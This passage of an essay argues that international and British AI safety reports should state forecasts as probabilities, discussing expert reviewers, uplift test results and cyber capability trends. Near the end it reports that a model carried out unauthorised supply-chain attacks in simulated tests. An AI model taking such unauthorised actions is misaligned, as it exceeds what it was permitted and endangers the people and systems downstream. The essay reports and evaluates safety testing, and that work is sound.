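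Scenarios can still help governments prepare for several possibilities, and the writers have a good reason for caution, since they think nobody can reliably predict when AI will gain particular abilities. But a minister deciding how much to spend on preparing for acceleration needs to know whether the chance of it is nearer 5% or 40%. If experts can't narrow it down further, they could report that range. When intelligence analysts fear that numbers would look too precise, Tetlock and Mellers likewise reply that putting numbers on a judgment is a way to find out how imprecise it is.

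Bengio and colleagues do include one forecast that someone could score, from a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which the median expert expected AI to use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. They also judge that developments since their first report, in January 2025, have largely matched the rapid progress it outlined. That check is useful, but readers would also need to know how likely the writers had thought rapid progress was.

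The report's reviewers include experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, senior researchers, civil society groups, and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers have full discretion over the text, so no government or company can insist on a change. Because so many reviewers disagree with each other, the writers can't conform to all of them, which should encourage self-criticism. But nearly every reviewer might accept a word such as "plausible", while many could dispute a probability.

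Britain's AI Security Institute, which helps to run the international report's secretariat, also tests AI models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives precise results with margins of error. People without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus if they used AI as well as the internet, with a likely range of 2.8 to 7.9. That range describes uncertainty about a completed experiment, not the probability that anyone will use such help to cause an outbreak.

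The institute tells readers not to treat the report as a forecast, but it estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete doubles at least every eight months. Many readers will extend that trend, and if it breaks, they will have made the mistaken forecast, not the institute. The warning is honest, since a trend in test results may not continue or carry over to real attacks. But it leaves ministers to make a prediction that the institute's experts could probably make better.

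Outsiders can check only part of this work because the institute relies mainly on its own tests and withholds the details of the most dangerous ones to prevent misuse. Reviewers with security clearance could repeat a sample of those tests, as engineers repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes forecasts, using a yardstick that ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. The country's AI Security Institute could start by forecasting its own test results. In September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a target through software that the target depends on. Staff who forecast results like these, as company assessors also could, would have little reason to fear blame, because a wrong forecast about a simulation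 harms nobody.
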